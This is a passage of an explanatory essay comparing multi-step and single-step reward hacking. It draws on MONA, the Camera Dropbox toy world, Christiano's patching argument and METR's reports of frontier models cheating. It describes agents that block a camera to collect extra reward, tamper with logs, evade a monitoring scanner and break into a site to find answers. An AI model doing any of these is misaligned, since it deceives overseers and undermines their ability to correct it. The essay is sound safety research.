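# Is multi-step reward hacking a distinct risk from single-step reward hacking?

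## What separates a one-step exploit from a multi-step one

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system high reward in training in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. The usual remedy is patching. Someone notices the exploit and changes the reward, the automatic check or the environment so that the exploit no longer earns high reward. Researchers dispute whether patching also works for multi-step exploits, in which an early action that looks harmless sets up a later one that collects the reward. These may be a harder kind of problem that patching will eventually fail to contain, or they may be the same problem with more steps.

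The question matters because developers now train agents on long tasks and often score only the result. In *T1* (2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues trained a Tencent model to work in a real computer terminal, sometimes for 300 turns or more on a single task, where each turn is a command and its output. At the end of a run, a verifier (a test program hidden from the agent) counts how many of its checks pass, and that count is the reward for the whole run. Yang and colleagues discarded tasks whose verifiers were too weak because an agent could in principle exploit this reward. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), rewarding only the final state leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained. Some exploit attempts in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, ran to 30 or 40 steps or more, though none earned reward. In *SpecBench* (2026),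 the worst hacking occurred on the largest coding tasks.

### How reward for a late result reaches an early action

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and reward. In Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent interacts with an environment over a series of time steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, called the reward. One complete attempt at the task is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. For a coding agent, the state is roughly the text of the session so far, an action is a command or a message, and the reward is often zero until the tests run at the end. Training changes the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

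The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the same book gives a shorter form, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, in which the return equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the following step.

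Suppose an episode has three actions with rewards 0, 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the return from each action onwards is 1, so the first action gets as much credit as the last. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$, they are 0, 0 and 1, so the first two actions get no credit for what they made possible. Sutton and Barto call an agent with $\gamma = 0$ "myopic".

Training methods pass the credit back in several ways. Some estimate each state's value, which is the return to expect from that state, and repeatedly correct the estimate using the values of the states that follow. A reward at move 40 first raises the value of the state just before it, then of the one before that, and after enough passes it reaches the opening moves. The Tencent model's training uses a second network, the critic, to distribute credit over the earlier turns from the verifier's score,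 which enters at the final token (the last fragment of text the model produced). Group Relative Policy Optimization, another common method, has no critic. It runs the same task several times and strengthens whatever the agent did in the runs that scored better than the others. The final reward then applies to a long series of decisions without identifying which of them helped, a problem that the method in *TRACE* (2026) addresses. The problem gets worse on longer tasks because a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step, according to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026).

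Outcome-based optimization is any training that rewards actions for the later results they lead to. This makes long tasks learnable. If an agent installs a missing library on turn 10 and the tests pass on turn 200, training reinforces the installation. It would equally reinforce a turn-10 edit that quietly weakened the tests.

The length of a task is separate from the optimization horizon, which is the number of steps over which training counts reward when it reinforces an action. Ordinary RL counts reward over the whole episode. But a developer could train on a 300-turn task with a horizon of one, so that each action is reinforced only for its immediate reward.

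### Reward that pays for the wrong thing

The reward a designer writes down seldom matches exactly what they want. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for subgoals such as capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a very similar problem in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its score still averaged 20 percent above that of human players. Google DeepMind (2020) later explained the case as one of reward shaping, which means rewarding an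 agent for progress along the way to make learning easier. In this case, the added rewards changed which policy earned the most reward overall.

The term "reward hacking" is used in two senses. The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a flawed training reward from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task given in a prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests. The two often occur together, but a model can cheat on a task even if no flawed reward taught it to. The distinction between one-step and multi-step hacks applies to the training sense, because it is defined in terms of reward and return. Benchmarks that catch trained models cheating are therefore less directly relevant to it.

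### One action or several

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a way of training agents without passing later reward back to earlier actions, defines both kinds of exploit. In a single-step hack, the policy takes an undesired action and receives a high reward for it. The paper's example is sycophancy, where a chatbot gives an answer that matches the user's beliefs and the user rates it highly. In a multi-step hack, the policy earns a high return from an undesired strategy that runs over several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return.

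Farquhar and colleagues explain in a footnote that a step ends when a reward arrives or when the environment gives a response that the policy could take into account. Steps therefore have no fixed length. A model in one of their environments can write up to 4,096 tokens, several pages of text, in one step, while an agent on a grid completes a step by moving one square. Critics can object that the boundary is arbitrary, because whoever builds the environment has some say in where the responses fall. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that several steps tend to be harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, because the agent can act differently depending on each response.

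The clause about joint necessity is mainly what distinguishes a multi-step exploit from a one-step exploit, because it requires that neither step produce the high return without the other. Honest plans can have this structure too. For example, installing a library achieves nothing until the program that needs it is run, and the program can't run without the library. Only the word "undesired" separates the hack from the plan, and measuring the return more carefully won't show whether that word applies.

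A short task can contain a multi-step hack. In the environment with the 4,096-token limit, an episode has two steps. The agent first writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes the program, and most of its reward for the program depends on the share of its own tests that pass. Another model grades the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they cover the problem. So the agent can write the same trivial test ten times, then write a program that handles only that case. It needs both steps to gain from the hack, because trivial tests earn no more than good ones would, and the program would fail against good tests.

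The same two-step task also has a single-step hack. On the second step, the model can write a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer. This works whatever the tests are, so the hack doesn't depend on the first step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post on *MONA*, report that their agent sometimes did this with one big if-else statement. It was not the best strategy under the final reward, which penalised long code.

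A long task need not contain a multi-step hack. An agent could work honestly for 299 turns and hard-code an answer on the last. Likewise, the 30 to 40 steps in the *SWE-Marathon* attempts measure how long the attempts lasted. An agent may spend nearly all of those steps searching, then exploit what it finds in a single action.

The boat's circuit of the lagoon seems to meet the definition of a multi-step hack, because steering back towards the targets earns no reward and hitting them once earns little. But anyone who watches a single lap can see what has gone wrong. A hack can have many steps and still be obvious, so the claim that multi-step hacks are hard to catch needs an argument beyond the definition.

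### Camera Dropbox in numbers

The clearest small example is Camera Dropbox, a toy world that Farquhar and colleagues adapted from a 2015 post by Stuart Armstrong. In most of their experiments, the board is a 4×4 grid containing an agent and two boxes, with a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera just past the right end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repackaged the public code with the same board and time limit.

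The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. An episode ends after 50 moves, or as soon as the camera detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box and stop, and they rely on the camera to enforce this.

Without discounting, the intended behaviour returns $1 - 0.01n$ over an episode of $n$ moves, which is always less than 1. A ten-move delivery returns 0.90.

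The agent can do better by first pushing one box onto the bottom row, between the camera and the hole. It then pushes the other box down the left-hand column into the hole. Because the camera's view is blocked, the episode continues, and the agent pushes the blocking box along the row into the hole too. The camera may see this second box go in, but by then the agent has received the reward for both boxes. The return over $n$ moves is $2 - 0.01n$, so a 20-move version returns 1.80. Even a version that uses all 50 moves returns 1.50, which is over half a point more than the fastest honest delivery.

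The parts of the strategy are worth much less separately:

| What the agent does | Reward from boxes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the camera clear, pushes in one box | 1 | $1 - 0.01n$, below 1 |
| Blocks the camera, pushes in no box | 0 | −0.50 |
| Blocks the camera, pushes in only the other box | 1 | 0.50 |
| Blocks the camera, pushes in both boxes | 2 | $2 - 0.01n$, at least 1.50 |

Blocking the camera by itself lowers the agent's reward, because nothing then ends the episode early and the agent is penalized for all 50 moves. Going for two boxes without blocking the camera gains nothing, because the camera ends the episode at the first box, before the second can score. The agent gets the extra point only by doing both, as the definition of a multi-step hack requires.

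Farquhar and colleagues also defined an ideal reward, which the agent never receives. It gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each one after that. Under this reward, the twenty-move hack scores −0.20 and the ten-move delivery scores 0.90. The delivery also scores 0.90 under the reward used in training, but the hack scores 1.80.

The blocking move shows the effect of passing reward back to earlier moves. Its own reward is −0.01, the same as for any other move that puts no box in the hole. But if it is move 6 of the twenty-move hack, the return from that move onwards is 1.85 (two boxes at 1 each, less 0.01 for each of fifteen moves), while no honest continuation can reach 1. Ordinary RL reinforces the blocking move because of this higher return. In the released reference run that Heath re-examined, the ordinary RL agent ended up hacking 91.5 percent of the time. With a horizon of one, the environment's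 reward would credit the move with only −0.01.

### The two positions

Camera Dropbox is easy to patch for anyone who understands the trick, because a penalty of 1 for the second box makes the hack's return negative. Farquhar and colleagues describe what patching requires in general. The overseer, which is whoever or whatever supplies the reward, must recognise that a trajectory is bad. The designers must then find a fix that does not break the agent and be able to replace the agent that is already running, all before any serious damage occurs. Farquhar and colleagues think reward hacking in present systems probably meets these conditions, but they expect that important parts of it eventually will not. Their follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, cites using AI to automate alignment research as a case where the problem matters, because good rewards for such work are hard to specify.

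On the distinct-risk view, multi-step hacks are a qualitatively harder problem than single-step ones because designers cannot foresee the combinations of steps or tell afterwards which step was at fault. Its proponents therefore argue that patching will fail as agents find strategies people do not understand, and that training must change how it passes reward back to early actions.

On the ordinary-gaming view, a multi-step hack is a familiar case of specification gaming, in which a flaw in the reward, verifier or environment lets an agent score well by doing something the designer did not want. Better environments and checks can fix that flaw, whether exploiting it takes one action or forty.

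## The case that multi-step reward hacking is a harder kind of problem

The distinct-risk view grew out of an older question about whether developers should reward an AI system for its results or for how it reached them. Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the choice in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post for Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust every part in whatever way raises a final score. In a process-based system, people break the task into steps they understand and judge the steps directly. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they had no record of similar telescopes to go by.

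Stuhlmüller and Byun's practical argument was that nobody can wait for the outcome of a forecast that covers several decades and then train on it. Their safety argument was that developers cannot write down a long-term objective such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they use stand-ins that do not fully distinguish "things seem good" from "things are good". A capable enough system will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is an easier way to get a high evaluation than doing the work.

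They also expected developers to drift towards training on outcomes anyway. A developer who starts with understandable parts can almost always improve any one measured score by training the whole system end to end, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. Image recognition and language processing had already moved to end-to-end training, and Yang and colleagues trained their terminal agent this way too.

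Stuhlmüller and Byun credited anything new in their post mainly to Jonathan Uesato and Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team who had moved to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). Holden Karnofsky also got the idea mainly from Christiano but meant something different by it. As Byrnes (2023) reads them in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Ought's version depends on limiting hidden computation between the readable steps, while Karnofsky's would allow an AI five hours of completely invisible brainstorming, provided that it had no contact with the outside world in that time. Karnofsky wanted the training signal for a proposed step to apply only to what the AI had done since the previous step.

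Karnofsky's version became *MONA*. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, wrote in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post that he probably got the idea from Christiano or his writings, and also from Uesato. By then "process supervision" had come to mean giving an agent a reward for each step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this does not remove the problem if ordinary RL still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent then learns a process that looks good at each step and also produces a high final score, and that process may include a hack. Farquhar and colleagues therefore attribute the danger to training that reinforces an early action for what it later makes possible. This claim is narrower than Ought's and easier to test.

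Their blog post names two "key assumptions" behind the claim: people can evaluate a single action more easily than a long trajectory, and single-step hacks are typically less dangerous.

### More plans than anyone can list

One reason for the first assumption is that an agent has more options when it can take several steps. Farquhar and colleagues don't quantify this, but a small example shows how fast the options multiply.

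Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions and takes 3 steps. After each of the first two steps, the environment gives one of 2 possible responses. If the agent ignores the responses, it follows one of $10^3 = 1{,}000$ fixed sequences. An agent that reacts needs a choice for every situation it could be in: one at the start, one for each of the 2 responses to its first action, and one for each of the 4 pairs of responses it could have seen by the third step. That makes 7 choices, with 10 options for each:

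$$10^{1+2+4} = 10^7 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

A fourth step adds 8 more choices, which gives $10^{15}$ conditional plans against 10,000 fixed sequences.

If the agent had to commit to all its actions at once, in one long step, it would choose from the fixed sequences. The gap between 1,000 and 10 million is therefore one way to understand Farquhar and colleagues' hypothesis that several steps are harder to evaluate than one step of similar length. They do not test this hypothesis, and they add that very long or very consequential single steps are also very hard to evaluate.

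The 10 million plans are a problem for an overseer who wants to know in advance what the agent might do in every case. An overseer who grades a finished run looks at one trajectory, and the example allows only 4,000 of those (1,000 sequences of actions, each with 4 possible pairs of responses). Even for the first overseer, one rule can cover many plans. In Camera Dropbox, a penalty for the second box leaves the agent nothing to gain from any route to two boxes, even if the designer imagined none of them.

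A larger space of plans is also harder for the agent to search. Farquhar and colleagues built an auction game in which two agents could have earned more by letting each other win cheaply. The agents tried this but went back to ordinary bidding. The researchers think the most likely cause was problems with the learning setup. The number of possible plans therefore supports the distinct-risk view only if we also assume that training finds profitable plans faster than designers can rule them out. That assumption is plausible because reinforcement learning doesn't have to list the plans, only strengthen the ones that happened to score well.

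### Early steps that spoil later judgments

An overseer could tolerate a huge number of possible plans if the final evaluation were always sound. But Farquhar and colleagues next argue that an agent with several steps can influence the evaluation before it takes place.

Blocking the camera in Camera Dropbox and writing ten trivial tests are both early actions that pass whatever check applies to them at the time. Pushing a box along a row is an ordinary move, and a trivial test is still a correct test.

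A single action, such as a sycophantic answer, can fool an evaluator, but the evaluator is at least looking at the action that fools them. If the agent tampered with the evaluation in an earlier step, an evaluator who looks only at the last step sees a good result and a measurement that appears to work.

Multi-step reward hacking can arise in training only if two conditions hold. The later evaluation must depend on something the agent can reach, and training must credit the later reward to the earlier action that interfered with the evaluation. Designers have some control over the first condition because they can hide the tests, as Yang and colleagues did, or run them on a machine the agent cannot access. Farquhar and colleagues worry about work where this separation is hard to maintain because the people judging the agent rely on the agent for part of the judgment.

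Adding a monitor may not help. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that developers train to make a profit by using a computer. It discovers that it can do this by emailing people ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Nobody foresaw this, but a basic scan of outgoing code catches it. If the developers then use the scan as a training penalty under ordinary RL, a capable agent might learn to keep sending the ransomware but compress its code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance, where a weak drug leaves behind the bacteria it cannot kill. They conclude that developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures should not train against a weak monitor with ordinary RL.

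The ransomware agent is hypothetical, but it shows why people who hold this view are wary of the usual response to a hack, which is to add another check. If the check contributes to the reward, the agent is also rewarded for evading it.

### States nobody has seen

Farquhar and colleagues put most weight on a third argument, that training can produce strategies no human understands. Their example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players, who at first took it for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A human overseer could not have predicted how much the move would help, and would probably have marked it down if scoring each move on its apparent merit.

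People could safely reward AlphaGo's Move 37 without understanding it, because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. The rules define exactly what counts as a win, so the result of the game measured what AlphaGo's designers wanted, however strange the positions became.

Most work that people want from AI agents is further from this ideal. Even in a video game such as StarCraft, where winning is fairly well defined, people may assume limits they haven't written down, such as how many actions a player can take per minute. Conversation and general computer use are so open-ended that designers struggle to write a reward that matches what they intend. A baffling plan that earns high reward could then be a good plan that humans never discovered, or a bad one that has taken the agent into circumstances where the reward no longer tracks what the designers wanted. Farquhar and colleagues think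 we cannot assume that people will notice when they are in this position, or be able to tell which explanation is right.

Farquhar and colleagues' blog post compares human oversight to a spotlight at night. People can judge what the agent does only within the lit area and have to guess about the rest. Research on scalable oversight tries to widen the light by giving human judges better tools, including help from other AI systems. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this can widen it enough, so they would rather remove the agent's incentive to leave the lit area.

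The number of steps matters because an agent can move far from anything familiar through actions that each look ordinary. The overseer must then judge the next action in a situation with no precedent. A single action starts from a situation the overseer can inspect, but the action itself can still be incomprehensible, as a very long block of code might be.

Move 37 is good evidence that reinforcement learning can find strategies that experts cannot follow at the time, but not that such strategies will earn high reward for bad results, because the rules of Go made that impossible. The experts also understood the move once they had seen the whole game, which is what an overseer reviewing a finished trajectory would hope to do. The claim that people will one day be unable to do this is a forecast, and Farquhar and colleagues present it as one, writing that they "anticipate" that AI systems will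 eventually exceed people's ability to detect their failures and foresee their plans.

### What has to go right for a patch to work

These arguments come together in Farquhar and colleagues' account of patching, which they say depends on four assumptions.

Farquhar and colleagues think agents will likely behave in undesired ways at some point without anyone being able to tell exactly where things went wrong, or even that anything did.

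The designers then need a fix that removes the problem without breaking the agent. They can add a term to the reward or retrain the model that supplies it. Farquhar and colleagues say this is often hard in practice, but that it may be manageable where the overseer can tell good trajectories from bad ones.

Farquhar and colleagues think it is safe to assume that existing and near-term agents can be replaced. That assumption could fail if an agent is running a complex real-time task that it cannot easily hand over, or if it has an incentive to resist being replaced. Researchers call the second difficulty the problem of corrigibility.

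An agent in a critical process might also do serious damage before the developers have finished.

The number of steps matters most for whether anyone notices the fault. Whether developers can replace an agent in time depends more on how capable it is and what it controls. A one-step hack by an agent running a power grid could be just as urgent as a multi-step one. If an overseer can still recognise bad trajectories, much of the case against patching applies to powerful agents in general, however many steps their hacks take.

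Farquhar and colleagues argue that multi-step hacks would also cause more harm, which is the second of their key assumptions. Designers who reward each step can choose steps small enough that no single one has much effect, but chaining many steps together removes that limit. Rewarding outcomes over a long period also strengthens the incentive to pursue convergent instrumental subgoals, which are things that help with almost any aim, such as money, influence or computing power. They expect a single-step hack to be more likely to be merely useless.

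Byrnes describes how this could build up. An AI takes a small power-seeking action that nobody notices and does better at its task as a result, so training reinforces the action. Over time, the actions become bolder, more skilful and better hidden, and training reinforces those too. This loop cannot start if the training signal never depends on the real-world consequences of the AI's actions. The AI would still learn to propose steps that look better to its human judges than they are, but Byrnes accepts Karnofsky's argument that this is not the kind of tendency that leads to an AI escaping control. He thinks this kind of training does not solve the much harder problem of an AI that behaves perfectly throughout training and then turns on its developers.

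The comparison of harms holds only while each step is small. An agent that writes and deploys a large program in one step could do far more damage than one that clicks forty buttons one at a time. Farquhar and colleagues call their preference for single-step hacks a "pragmatic argument" because designers have to shrink each step until they can evaluate it accurately.

They are no more optimistic about the other standard remedies. One common remedy keeps the trained policy close to the one it started from, but closeness is a poor measure of danger, and designers who can't see the hacking can't tell how close to keep it. Restricting an agent to low-risk actions works in settings that people understand well, but in the real world there are usually too many ways to achieve the same result for designers to block all the harmful ones.

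This argument was about future systems, not those of early 2025. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to start with more monitoring, called their own method "probably unnecessary" for then-current systems and recommended against using it on them. Shah, answering a question under the blog post, wrote that there was not much serious reward hacking at all, let alone the multi-step kind. The team published early to understand the method's trade-offs before anyone needed to use it.

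### How fixing one hack can train for a longer one

In 2022, Christiano made another argument, about how patching affects the agent over time. He was commenting on an essay by Barak and Edelman, who doubted that AI systems would take control of the world through superior long-term planning.

Christiano gives the example of a company that wants an AI to write code for its business. The company could judge the code without running it, by having people read it and asking the AI to explain its decisions. Or it could run the code and see how it performs and what users say in the first hour. He expects companies to run the code because the test is so useful. But training on the results also favours an AI that writes software that hides signs of trouble, for instance by altering logs or faking user reports.

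Suppose the company discovers this a month later, when it talks to users through some other channel. The obvious fix is to label those incidents as bad and train on them, which will quickly reduce the tampering that the company found. But an AI would pass the new training whether it had learned not to tamper with the measurements at all or only not to tamper in ways that the company would catch later.

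The first round of training counted results over an hour, and the patched version counts them over a month, so an action today earns credit for how things will look to an investigator in four weeks. If the AI has learned the wrong lesson, the company has taught it to care about a much longer period than the task required, and has the same conflict with it on a larger scale. Each further patch of this kind lengthens the optimization horizon. Christiano fears that companies would keep training away every failure they could correct until only the ones they could not correct remained.

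He thought this could happen even if nobody trained on the incidents. For example, if 5 percent of AI systems have long-term goals and 95 percent have short-term ones, and the company discards the short-term systems as they are caught tampering, only the 5 percent remain. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about why an AI might come to care about what happens after its training episode, describes a similar mechanism, in which engineers who keep adjusting a training setup select among agents over a longer period than any one episode. That selection may be fairly weak, because engineers choose among few agents, and the post leaves open whether it is strong enough to produce long-term goals. Carlsmith, who has studied the conditions under which an AI might scheme against its developers, thinks that training an AI on longer episodes affects whether it acquires goals that extend beyond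 the episode.

On the ordinary-gaming view, examining results for longer and more carefully improves the reward. Christiano argues that this standard remedy could also contribute to the problem. He agrees that it catches more hacks, but says the ones it misses will tend to be those that stay hidden for longer. He put the chance of tampering becoming a significant problem at about 40 percent if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time, and called that figure a wild guess.

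Edelman objected that the story requires companies to ignore the concern Christiano was raising. He thought even a superhuman AI would probably find it difficult to cover up tampering almost perfectly, so some of the bad effects should come to light and alarm people. He also expected the companies themselves to suffer much of the harm. To him, using such an AI seemed more like relying on shoddy accounting, which businesses already take expensive steps to avoid, than like emitting carbon dioxide, which harms others.

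Christiano accepted that tampering would hurt companies and that people would broadly agree the risk was possible. But he replied that this gives a company a reason to make the visible problem go away, and that a little more training on a competent model may do that without fixing the cause. He thought that people, if they were organised about it, could most likely measure by experiment whether a model had stopped tampering or had only stopped the tampering its developers could find.

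## The case that it is ordinary specification gaming

Hardly anyone defends the ordinary-gaming view as a single position. Its parts come from people who were mostly arguing about something else. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave a definition in which the number of steps plays no role, but they were asking when developers can safely optimise an imperfect reward, and their answer was close to never. *We need to RL less*, a forum post from the middle of 2026, treats hackable environments as something developers already know how to fix, yet warns that reward hacking "might kill us all". The ordinary-gaming view is that the number of steps in a hack is a poor guide to how hard it will be to fix. Someone can hold this view and still think reward hacking is a serious danger.

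### When serious hacking was rare

In January 2025 the view hardly needed defending. When a reader of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post asked why companies had not already adopted the method if it worked, Shah replied that there was little serious hacking of any kind.

That scarcity was weak evidence that patching could handle multi-step hacks, because the training that would produce them was still difficult. The team wrote in the same comments that they had tried more realistic settings and found it "really hard" to get multi-step RL working on language models. They had also put some effort into building environments where simple training would produce easily visible hacking.

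Shah's remark was soon out of date. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Its methods of searching for hacks did not find the same cases, so METR thought its total might be a significant underestimate. It also had trouble deciding what to count as reward hacking. In one programming-contest task, the agent often wrote code to read the answers, wrongly assuming it had access to them. METR counted this even though there was nothing to read.

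Nearly all the examples in *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* came from models trained with a lot of RL, which may teach a model to persist and to try unlikely solutions when it has no better ones. *We need to RL less* recounts that by the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answer to its task.

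These are mostly cases of models cheating on assigned tasks, and they don't show which training reward, if any, caused the habit. Still, defenders of the ordinary-gaming view must now argue from what single-step and multi-step hacks have in common, because they can no longer claim that serious hacking is rare.

### One definition for hacks of any length

Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions. The true reward captures what the designer wants, and the proxy is what the designer actually wrote down. Under each of them, every policy has a value $J$, which is the return it earns on average. The two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, in opposite orders:

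$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, an agent that improves its proxy score can never do worse by the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen. This is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the other two rooms are worth 2 to the owner and the attic only 1. Roughly, the owner can leave things out as long as their combined value is no more than that of any single thing the reward includes.

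It makes no difference to this test whether the robot picks its rooms in one decision or gets them clean through ten thousand separate movements. The formula for a policy's value makes the point exact:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. One step can still depend on another, because an agent has to block the camera to reach the states where it can deliver two boxes. But that dependence only affects which visit counts are possible, and the test for hackability compares the totals.

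Camera Dropbox meets the definition because its twenty-move hack scores higher than the ten-move delivery under the training reward but lower under the ideal reward. A sycophantic answer, which takes only one step, also meets the definition if users rate it above an honest answer that would have served them better.

Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition also compares whole policies and does not refer to the number of steps.

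Skalse and colleagues' definition also covers the case that worried Farquhar and colleagues, where an early step spoils a later judgment. Researchers often call this reward tampering, and some separate it from reward gaming, in which the agent scores too well without interfering with anything. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and find the separation imprecise. They argue that a reward function could in principle prohibit tampering if the state captures its effects. That condition holds in Camera Dropbox, where the board shows that a box is in front of the camera, so the designers could penalise the blocking move itself. It would fail for an agent that altered records on a machine nobody was watching.

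Several of the older cases already involved many steps. Besides the boat race, Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which fooled the learned model that supplied its reward. Researchers noticed this hack and could explain it in a sentence, though any list of known hacks leaves out those that nobody noticed.

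Multi-step and single-step reward hacking share a definition, which implies that multi-step hacks need no new kind of flaw in the reward. Multi-step hacking may still be a harder problem, but anyone who thinks so has to find the difficulty somewhere else.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

A second argument is that whether a hack is single-step or multi-step depends on what the designer counts as a step. In a coding environment that gives its reward when the agent runs the tests, an agent might weaken the tests with one command, see that the edit worked, and run them with another. Neither command would have earned the reward alone, so this is a multi-step hack by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. If the agent puts both commands in one script, it has taken one undesired action for a high reward, which is a single-step hack. Both versions leave the files in the same state, and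 the developer would fix either one by making the tests read-only.

If a designer treated the whole episode as one action, every multi-step hack would become a single-step one. Farquhar and colleagues rule this out for an agent that reacts along the way, in a footnote defining what ends a step. But training can divide the work at different points. In the comments on the blog post, a reader imagined training an agent on actions of about ten tokens each, enough to click a button, and Shah recommended much larger steps of perhaps 100 such actions. An agent that clicks forty buttons and watches the screen in between has taken forty steps by the footnote's definition, but training on Shah's larger steps could reward all forty clicks at once.

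The boundary between single-step and multi-step reward hacking looks even less natural in language models. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and a reward for the finished answer reinforces the tokens at the beginning as well as the end. One step in Farquhar and colleagues' coding environment can contain 4,096 tokens, so reward can already pass back through thousands of tokens within what they call a single step.

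Farquhar and colleagues reply that the distinction concerns how training assigns reward. In their main experiments, they gave ordinary RL and myopic training the same feedback and varied only whether later reward reached earlier actions. If the whole episode is one step, there are no later rewards, so the two methods become the same. Relabeling an episode as a single action therefore removes the protection that myopic training was supposed to give.

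Camera Dropbox can be used to work this out in numbers. Suppose that both boxes go in during the last ten moves of the twenty-move hack, and that training counts only the environment's reward within the current step:

| Moves in one step | Reward for the first step of the hack | Reward for the first step of a ten-move honest delivery | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | Neither |
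| 10 | −0.10 | 0.90 | The delivery |
| 20 | 1.80 | 0.90 | The hack |

The board and the reward function are the same in every row. When each training step covers one move, the reward provides no useful signal, so myopic training usually needs an overseer to judge whether a move is promising. With ten moves per step, training favours the honest delivery, and with twenty it teaches the hack. Developers who optimise the result of a complete run have in effect chosen the setting in the bottom row.

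So the reply answers the charge that "multi-step" is only a label. Even if we can choose where one step ends and the next begins, that choice changes what the agent learns.

The reply gives much less support to the claim that multi-step hacks are harder to fix. The table shows which behaviour training will reinforce, but not whether a designer would notice the hack or know how to fix it. The penalty for a second box works just as well with twenty moves per step. The way training assigns reward implies that multi-step hacks are harder to patch only if, as Farquhar and colleagues separately assume, an overseer can judge one step more reliably than a whole trajectory. The larger steps Shah recommends make that assumption less likely to hold.

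### If the flaw is in the reward, fix the reward

The most practical argument for treating multi-step reward hacking as ordinary specification gaming is that rewarding exactly what the designer wants removes any exploit, no matter how many steps it takes.

*We need to RL less* attributes most of the hacking in recent models to training at the edge of competence, on tasks that a model passes only once in, say, 64 tries. The post proposes easier tasks that a model passes in about four tries. It says of the other causes of reward hacking, "Fortunately we know how to address them." It recommends catching hacking during training, making environments harder to hack and checking that the tasks can be solved honestly. The post lists these remedies in one sentence without arguing for them, but none of them depends on how many steps a hack takes.

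Readers pointed out that the main proposal would mean giving up some capabilities, and one seemed to doubt that people would agree to this. Another suggested that a lab might make up for easier tasks by using ten times as many, and gave made-up figures in which this produced the same capability gain with a tenth of the misalignment. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the real figures were similar.

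To find and fix flawed environments, developers could track a reasonably accurate measure of hacking, taken from the model's internal activity, without making it part of the reward. When the measure started to rise, they would halt the run and check which environments the model was training on then, and which of those it had suddenly begun to pass. They would read its transcripts to find the trick. Then they would repair every environment with the same flaw, go back to a copy of the model from before the hacking began, and resume training.

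Restarting training when a measure detects a hack avoids the problem in Farquhar and colleagues' ransomware example, because the agent gains nothing by fooling the measure. The agent could still happen upon a hack that the measure misses, and training would reinforce it. Developers who restart many times also discard only the versions they catch, which is a mild form of the selection that worried Christiano. The method also requires someone who can recognise the hack in the transcripts.

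The forum post *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* includes MONA as a possible way to avoid multi-step hacks, alongside remedies for hacks of any length. One such remedy is distillation, in which developers train a model that hacks, then train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate it only on trajectories without hacks. This still requires a way to identify which trajectories contain hacks.

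### Long hacks and unfixable hacks

Whether a hack takes several steps and whether anyone can fix it are separate questions, and each combination of answers has an example:
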